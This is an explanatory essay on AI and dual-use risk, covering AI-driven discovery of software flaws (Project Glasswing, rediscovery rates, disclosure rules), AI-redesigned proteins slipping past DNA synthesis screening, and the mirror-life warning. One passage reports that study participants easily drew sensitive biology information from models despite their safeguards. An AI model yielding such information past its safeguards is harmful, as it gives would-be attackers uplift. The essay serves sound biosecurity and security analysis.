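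The lasting remedy was Microsoft's patch, which closed the flaw to every version of the worm and to anything else that exploited it. The patch had been available for eight weeks when WannaCry struck. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had told trusts to install it, but nobody had a formal way to check whether they had. Most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows that the patch covered. Registering the address gave owners of unpatched machines another chance to install the patch, and by Sunday evening 44 per cent of England's GP practices had installed the necessary patches.

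Installing a patch on one computer is cheap, but every computer needs one, including scanners that hospitals can't update themselves, so the complete repair is slower and more expensive than registering an address. On 27 June, six weeks after WannaCry, another worm struck, centred on Ukraine. It used the same stolen tool and had no off switch. Kryptos Logic cites losses of at least $300 million at the courier company FedEx and $200 million to $300 million at the shipping line Maersk. Patching alone would not have stopped this worm, because it could also steal passwords and use them to reach other machines.

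## AI searches for software flaws

Before WannaCry could spread, somebody had to find the Windows flaw it used, and few people had the skill for that kind of search. In 2026 AI models began to find thousands of flaws in widely used software, and maintainers began to receive reports of the same flaw from several finders at once. The symmetry argument rests on the assumption that if one person found something easily, others can too. For software, people can check this assumption by counting how often different finders report the same flaw.

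### One search, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A flaw that the makers don't know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it.

A search finds the same things whatever the searcher intends: where the code goes wrong, what conditions cause the fault, and usually a reproducer, a small test that triggers the fault on demand. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, insist on a reproducer because they can't otherwise tell whether a repair works. *Security bugs*, in the kernel's documentation, adds that working exploits are "extremely helpful", and an attacker would want the same material.

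Once a flaw is found, a defender has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker has to turn the flaw into a working exploit and get past the target's other defenses. The patch can help the attacker, because comparing the old program with the new one shows what changed, and machines without the update still have the flaw. A patch is the clearest example of a specific fix, so if cheap protection ever reveals a cheap way to do harm, it should do so with patches.

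### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched a project to repair important software with AI before attackers had comparable tools. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave them and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

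One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had reached five million times. These flaws were clearly hard to find with earlier methods.

A small actor could not run a project on this scale, and only a large company can train such a model. But a small team can use one, and many models on general sale can also find flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, mentions that the site's own AI-assisted search has found 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects. The site has reported them all, and the projects have fixed 80 per cent. The tools are also improving fast. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 per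 cent of the flaws in an academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic then widened the project (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), and in October it moved the members into a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

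Most partners repair their own products without publishing the details, so outsiders can follow only Anthropic's search of open-source software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
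| Flaws that maintainers received reports about | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because the firms had reviewed only one candidate in six and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. The confirmed flaws include some that had already been reported and others that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because users can't normally reach the affected code. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without a firm's review. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and patches protect only the people who install them, as the WannaCry attack showed.

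### Why maintainers fixed so few

VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed the project closely and is unimpressed. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes. That was 15 more than in early September, while the list of candidate flaws had grown by nearly 12,000.

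The lower figure, 217, counts only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, according to KIberblick. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. By that broader measure, the September total was 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers therefore patched about 200 flaws in those two months, while the list of candidates grew more than fifty times as fast.

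Garrity also questions how much the findings matter. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine still awaited a verdict. VulnCheck traces these reports to an Anthropic scanning service that sends its results to maintainers without human review. The 94.2 per cent figure therefore does not cover them, but Stenberg still had to read them.

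The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was blunter, writing in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. The ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, which anyone can check against the details once they are released. Until then, a fingerprint can't show whether the flaw is real or serious. Schneier also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, Glasswing is less impressive but the danger is greater, because attackers could do the same with models they already have.

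Anthropic says too few people are available to check and repair the flaws. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: the usual 90 days for a repair had not run out, some patches are released without announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. By October, Anthropic had checked by hand only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Companies repairing their own code were much quicker. In three weeks, customers using one of Anthropic's publicly available models patched more than 2,100 flaws. This supports Anthropic's explanation, though the curl reports suggest that some of the unrepaired "flaws" needed no repair.

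An attacker can skip most of this work. A defender has to sort real flaws from false reports, repair each one and persuade users to update, while an attacker needs only a few flaws that work. Making the search easier therefore saves an attacker a larger share of the total effort. One flaw is often not enough, though. Mythos Preview had to combine several in the Linux kernel to get from an ordinary account to complete control of a machine.

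The slow repairs matter more if other people can find the flaws on Anthropic's list. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that working through them all would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months, and expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

### How often others find the same flaw

Rediscovery occurs when a second party independently finds the same weakness. A defender's discovery is little evidence of what attackers can do if nobody else ever finds the weakness, but if three strangers report it within a week, an attacker could probably have found it too.

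Before AI, it seemed fairly rare for outsiders to find a flaw that someone else already held. Lillian Ablon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 207 zero-day flaws and their exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of such flaws a year, according to conference slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, and the average flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years. If that rate held steady, others would find about a third of the collection within seven years.

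Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated a higher rate of rediscovery. They examined more than 2,600 flaws and, after revising their first results, found that 12.7 per cent had more than one discoverer. The rate ranged from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. In both products, over 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

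The two figures measure different things. RAND compared a private collection of flaws with those that later became public, while Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicates in the records of particular products. Neither could count the flaws that attackers found and kept secret, so the true rates were probably higher.

By the spring of 2026, the Linux kernel's security team was routinely receiving duplicate reports of flaws. Willison (2026) quotes an account by Willy Tarreau, a software developer who works with the team. Reports to its mailing list had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope. Every day, two people would report the same flaw, perhaps using slightly different tools. Tarreau said this "never happened before". Willison posted the account on 3 April, four days before Anthropic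 announced Glasswing. A few partners already had Mythos Preview by then, but most of the people finding these flaws were presumably using models that anyone could rent.

A month later, Tarreau (2026) proposed a new rule in *Documentation*, a message to other kernel developers. Under the rule, now in the kernel's instructions, anyone who finds a flaw with the help of AI "must treat it as public". The stated reason is that several researchers using AI keep finding the same flaw at once, "often on the same day". The finder should mention that a reproducer exists but not publish it, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

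The rule changes how soon a repair is released. If a flaw is still secret, the kernel team may hold back a finished patch for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can prepare to install it. It releases patches for publicly known flaws at once. In effect, the team now assumes that an attacker may already know about any flaw that AI can find, in which case secrecy only delays the repair. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is rising, without giving a rate. It also cuts the time before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 or 45, starting with flaws reported in January 2027.

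On oss-security, a mailing list about flaws in open-source software, Stanley (2026) asked in April, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, whether to assume that others could easily find any flaw AI had found, and to give up on secrecy. Coopersmith (2026) replied in the same discussion that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to favor this approach. ROI AI (2026), writing from a company's sales email address, disagreed because it had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. It had reported a dozen or so flaws to one large project, and nobody had called them invalid or already known.

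A dozen reports are too few to show much about how often two people find the same flaw. If 12.7 per cent of flaws had a second finder, as in the 2017 data, twelve reports would contain no duplicate about one time in five. ROI AI's experience is evidence against a very high rate in that one project, and is compatible with daily duplicates in the Linux kernel, which many more people search. The same message contains a better point about priorities, which is that maintainers have good reason to repair a flaw first if two people have found it, because a third person can probably find it too.

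Stanley also suggested that AI services might learn from what their users type, so that one person's discovery makes the same flaw easier for the next user to find. Some duplicates would then be leaks, which are weaker evidence of how easy the flaw was to find. The people running the software would be in equal danger either way.

The Glasswing ledger contains 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that match another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck took them instead as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The ledger lists flaws that were already known elsewhere as "withdrawn", along with entries that Anthropic dropped for unrelated reasons, so outsiders can't work out how often other people find the same flaws. Garrity's earlier reviews give better evidence of rediscovery. They identify 18 flaws that had patches before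 Anthropic reported them, and describe one in the encryption software OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws nobody has found yet. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

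Suppose that two teams search the same program separately. One finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 8 are on both lists. The team with 80 has found 8 per cent of the other team's flaws. If it was equally likely to find any flaw in the program, it has found about 8 per cent of them all, and since 80 is 8 per cent of 1,000, the program has about 1,000 flaws. In general,

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that the two teams find, *m* is the number on both lists and *N* is the estimated total. Together the teams have found 100 + 80 − 8 = 172 different flaws, which leaves 828. If 40 flaws are on both lists, the estimate falls to 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The teams have then found 140 of them, and only 60 remain.

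On these numbers, the more reason there is to fear that attackers can find the same flaw, the less there is to fear that many others remain. With 8 flaws in common, each team had little chance of finding a given flaw on the other's list, but patching both lists would remove only 17 per cent of the total. With 40 in common, an attacker as capable as either team could well find a given flaw before the patch arrived, but patching both lists would remove 70 per cent of the total, making the search far more worthwhile.

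In real searches, the estimate is usually too low, partly because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy to find. One team finds 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and the other finds 50 easy and 30 hard. If each team's discoveries are random among the easy flaws and among the hard ones, about 30 easy flaws and one hard one will be on both lists. The formula then gives a little over 250, about a quarter of the real number, because the overlap comes almost entirely from the easy flaws.

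Shared tools have the same effect. Two teams that give the same model similar instructions will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. If both produce the same list of 100, the formula estimates a total of 100 × 100 / 100 = 100, which implies that none remain, however many the model can't detect. Mozilla searched Firefox 148 with the older model, then found over ten times as many flaws two versions later with a newer one. If two teams had searched version 148 with the older model and found mostly the same flaws, they would have concluded that few were left. So daily duplicate reports of Linux kernel flaws are not evidence that the kernel is nearly free of them.

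The estimate can also be too high. If one team reads only the networking code and the other reads only the file-handling code, their lists will have little in common even when the program has few flaws.

A low rate of duplicates is even harder to interpret when nobody knows how many flaws outsiders found. RAND's 5.7 per cent a year is consistent with outsiders finding 57 flaws a year out of 1,000, or about six out of 100. Herr, Ablon and colleagues say flaws may be so dense that disclosing one adds only modest protection, or so hard to find that rediscovery is unlikely. If flaws are dense, an attacker who misses one can use another, and the symmetry argument looks strong. If they are hard to find, the defender needed unusual skill or luck, which a small actor with bad intentions can't count on.

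### What attackers have done so far

VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the public catalogue of software flaws from the start of 2026 to 9 November. It attributed 442 of them to Anthropic and knew of two of those that attackers had exploited, or 0.45 per cent. That share may rise, because attackers take time to exploit a flaw and it takes more time for others to notice.

Even if attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, the number they exploit can be large. If they exploited one in a hundred, a catalogue of 93,450 entries would include about 930 that they had used, and that number would double if the catalogue doubled and the share stayed the same. But the catalogue grows mostly when people report flaws, so part of any increase comes from defenders searching harder.

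Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an exponential rise in vulnerabilities and a wave of critical flaws in late October that people called "Black October". Lambert sees that wave as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. The Wall Street Journal had reported that emergency responders were under strain, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system was working.

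Glasswing's head start lasts only until attackers have comparable models. Those will most likely be open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. In October the research group Epoch AI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and put its lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for previous open-weight models.

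By October or November, six or seven months after Glasswing launched, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Open-weight models may need longer than that to match Mythos Preview, because AISI counted it among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, but a weaker model can still be useful to an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, which a small actor could afford. In this case the fix itself showed where to attack, though only while users were still waiting for the update.

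## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a particular gene can send its sequence to a company online and receive the DNA by post. Many suppliers check these orders for dangerous sequences before making the DNA. In late 2023, two Microsoft researchers found that AI could disguise a dangerous order from the checking software, and a group of companies and nonprofits repaired the software before the public heard about the flaw. The repair was much like a software patch, but getting past the check gives an attacker only a tube of DNA, which is less than the control gained by getting past a computer's last barrier.

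### What the companies sell and what they check

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, and their order is its sequence. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually tells a cell how to make a protein. Synthesis companies make DNA to order, and some manufacturers sell benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material.

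Suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with known "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. US health department guidance, described on the ASPR page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer. Neither check is enough alone, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and a customer with a respectable address may still intend harm.

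Screening began with companies rather than governments. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that synthesis could be misused. In the mid-2000s private organisations wrote screening software for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

Screening is cheap protection mainly because a few suppliers serve many customers. When a DNA company updates its screening software, the update covers all its customers at once without their having to do anything. Microsoft's Windows patch, by contrast, had to be installed on every vulnerable computer before it could stop WannaCry. Screening software is also available for free from two small nonprofits, IBBIS (the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science) and SecureDNA.

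Screening costs money even with a free tool, because someone still has to question customers and follow up suspicious orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that careful companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. A supplier pays for its own screening while most of the benefit goes to everyone else, so even a small cost can deter some suppliers from screening.

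### The gap that Microsoft found

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a bioscientist on his team, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They asked whether screening software would still recognise a dangerous protein after AI had redesigned it. Horvitz compares the redesign to paraphrasing a sentence, because a protein may keep its structure, and perhaps its function, when much of its sequence changes. Software that looks for familiar sequences can then miss it.

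In a computer simulation, Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of versions of one toxin, and most might have got past the screening systems that DNA companies used, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The full study included more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's public radio report *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

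Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They had worked with four companies to test screening methods and write patches. Donlon, reporting for the engineering site GlobalSpec, says the patches updated the threat databases and fine-tuned the software. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences.

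Nobody made any of the designed proteins for the study, so these figures measure what the software recognises, not how toxic the proteins are. "Most dangerous" refers to the designs that a computer predicted would still work like the original. If few of the 75,000 variants would work, the gap was less serious than that number suggests, but the remaining 3 per cent matters more if many would. Making the proteins would settle the question, but it would also mean producing the toxins that screening is supposed to stop people from making.

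A 3 per cent miss rate also doesn't mean that an attacker has a 3 per cent chance of success. An attacker wouldn't know which designs the screening software misses or which of those work, and a failed attempt could lead to a call from the supplier or the police. By contrast, someone attacking software can usually test an exploit in private on a copy of the program.

Horvitz expects more gaps, including some unrelated to proteins. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, says it will also be hard to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous, since existing software looks for known ones. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, an early demonstration of a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins that doesn't impair their function. Such a mark could help a supplier trace a design to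 the tool that made it, but only if that tool adds one.

### Who learned what, and when

Horvitz's team released its results through coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security in which researchers tell those who can fix a weakness before they tell the public. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the team approached the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and alerted biosecurity experts in US federal agencies. The team then worked confidentially with its partners for ten months on tests and patches. The partners included people who could put a patch into use, such as a technical lead at IBBIS and a vice president of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, who both discuss the project in a Microsoft podcast. The team published about two years after it began, once suppliers had widely adopted the patches.

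Linux developers, by contrast, now treat any flaw found with AI as public from the start. Both choices make sense. People working independently often report the same Linux flaw on the same day, and millions of machines need the patch. There is no comparable count of how often others rediscover gaps in DNA screening, and far fewer organisations need to install a fix. Still, the design software was freely available, so the secrecy relied partly on the hope that nobody with bad intentions would think of the same experiment in the meantime.

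Even after the repair, publishing the methods that had exposed the gap could help someone look for another. But other scientists would need those methods to check the work or improve the screening. Horvitz consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the results, while others wanted restraint.

They settled on managed access, which means giving sensitive results only to vetted applicants. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out how it works:

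- Anyone can read the paper, but IBBIS holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by how hazardous they are.
- A researcher who wants them gives IBBIS a name, an affiliation and a purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement for the material they receive, which includes a promise not to disclose it.
- IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue.

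Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The editors of *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Horvitz believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to deal with an information hazard. Biologists had argued for years over whether to publish risky results, and tiered access let them publish some of the material and restrict the rest. But most readers have to take part of the evidence on trust, and a committee meant to keep out impostors can also turn away an unknown scientist with a good idea.

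### How far a DNA order is from a catastrophe

The study gives the symmetry argument some support. Two Microsoft employees found a real weakness using free tools. They didn't obviously need Microsoft's resources to find it, so a capable small actor could probably have found it too.

It doesn't follow that a small actor could have caused a catastrophe, because the patch closed a gap at only one step, obtaining the DNA. Someone who received the DNA would still have to make a working toxin or pathogen from it, produce enough, and deliver it to victims without getting caught. The examples that Horvitz names are toxins, which don't multiply as viruses do, so an attacker who wants more victims needs more of the toxin and a way to reach them.

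*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how hard the laboratory steps are. It reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off.

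Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is less conclusive than it looks because there were only nine successes. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and on most tasks they got further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

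I find the overall failure rate more informative than the comparison. About 94 per cent of the participants failed, although they had a fully equipped laboratory, a stocked supply room and unlimited attempts. An attacker working alone would have to arrange all of that in secret, and would then face production and delivery, which the trial didn't cover. The core tasks are a serious obstacle for most people, but nine beginners completed them in a single summer, five of them without AI.

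### Does AI make the later steps easier?

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts working without AI had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

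The results differ so much from those of the laboratory trial at least partly because the tasks were different. A model can answer questions about a failed experiment but can't do the physical work. The models' age doesn't explain the difference, since they came from about the same period as those in the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also finds mixed evidence, with larger gains on digital work than at the bench. It suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, trials with beginners understate how much AI would help the people most likely to succeed.

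Researchers disagree about why AI helped so little in the laboratory. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a thing and can't easily get from a text. If that is the main obstacle, better chatbots will do little to remove it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a less comforting explanation, which is that the models often gave wrong advice. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit where they work, and the RAND Corporation had reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Hong and colleagues had already noticed some of the wrong advice, particularly on a task where the models frequently recommended the wrong materials.

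In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of practice, since the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. People with decades of experience may underestimate how hard the basics are for beginners, and the trial's 144 failures suggest as much, but its nine successes support the article's argument.

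Better advice should help people whose main problem was bad advice, but nobody can tell from conversation records how many of them would then have finished. Repeating the trial with current models would be a better test, but companies mostly run cheaper ones. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection tested whether it gave novices more help than an existing Chinese model did with writing a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that this test did not cover laboratory skill, access to materials and equipment, or whether the plans would work. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

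In 2025, a repaired gap in DNA screening was weak evidence that anyone could cheaply cause a catastrophe, because someone who obtained the DNA still faced several hard steps. If AI makes those steps easier, such a gap will be stronger evidence, and screening will matter more because fewer other obstacles will remain.

### The law at the end of 2026

Screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that makes screening a condition of federal research funding. It replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly certified their own compliance, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The new rules take effect in stages, ending in October 2027.

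Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

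NTI approves of the design but objects that it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Many suppliers may screen every order anyway, because they sell to both kinds of customer, but they are not required to. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes three American biosecurity experts who welcome the policy with similar reservations. One of them, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, hopes the policy will push companies to screen all customers, which would make it harder for a skilled individual acting alone to get dangerous DNA.

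A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen orders, with audits and tests in which examiners try to get dangerous orders through, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The idea has unusually broad support. An open letter of June 2026 calling for such a law, introduced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), was signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American companies that make DNA. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, because a law would impose the same cost on their competitors. In November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the House and Senate bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January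 2027.

The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025, as part of a draft Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep selling to American customers.

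The protection that screening gives depends on the suppliers that don't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80 per cent of suppliers screen and each of those has a 90 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous order. Someone who picked a supplier at random would then be stopped 72 per cent of the time, but someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them and not be stopped.

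For this reason Sentinel Bio also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning enough public uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This is reasonable while coverage is incomplete, but it also prevents customers from identifying careless suppliers and taking their business elsewhere. A law that covered every supplier would make this ambiguity much less necessary.

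Even screening every order would leave other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that work whether a pandemic starts in nature or in a laboratory.

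## The warning against mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to make mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Some of the 38 had spent years working towards it. They only had to persuade people not to start, whereas DNA companies had to repair screening software already in use. The warning took a paper, a long technical report and a series of meetings, while building a mirror bacterium would probably take decades and hundreds of millions of dollars.

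### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, much as a left hand has the same parts as a right hand but doesn't fit a right-handed glove. This property is called chirality. Living things use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, the units of proteins, and right-handed sugars, including those in DNA, as WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains. Mirror life would consist entirely of the opposite forms. It doesn't exist, and it can't evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and an organism's molecules would all have to reverse at once.

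Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. The body is slow to break them down and often doesn't react to them, so they may make longer-lasting medicines. These molecules can't reproduce, but a mirror bacterium could, and the same resistance would make it dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly or not at all to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to recognise it, and most antibiotics would probably not work. In their warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

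### How the researchers changed their minds

For a long time mirror life sounded exciting, and even safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed it as a sealed-off setting for experiments because it would not interact with other organisms. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute said in an interview for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended.

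The foundation then gave a group of researchers $4 million to design and build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), though *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) puts the grant at $3 million. Chinese and European funders supported related work. One of the American recipients, the biologist Kate Adamala, told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life".

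Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, after another team made the first mirror protein. Few people took it seriously, because a whole mirror organism seemed remote. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, returned to the danger while compiling files on catastrophic biological risks. In 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whose biosecurity research included mirror life. According to Ornes, Esvelt explained his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, over dinner in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took the question to leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him.

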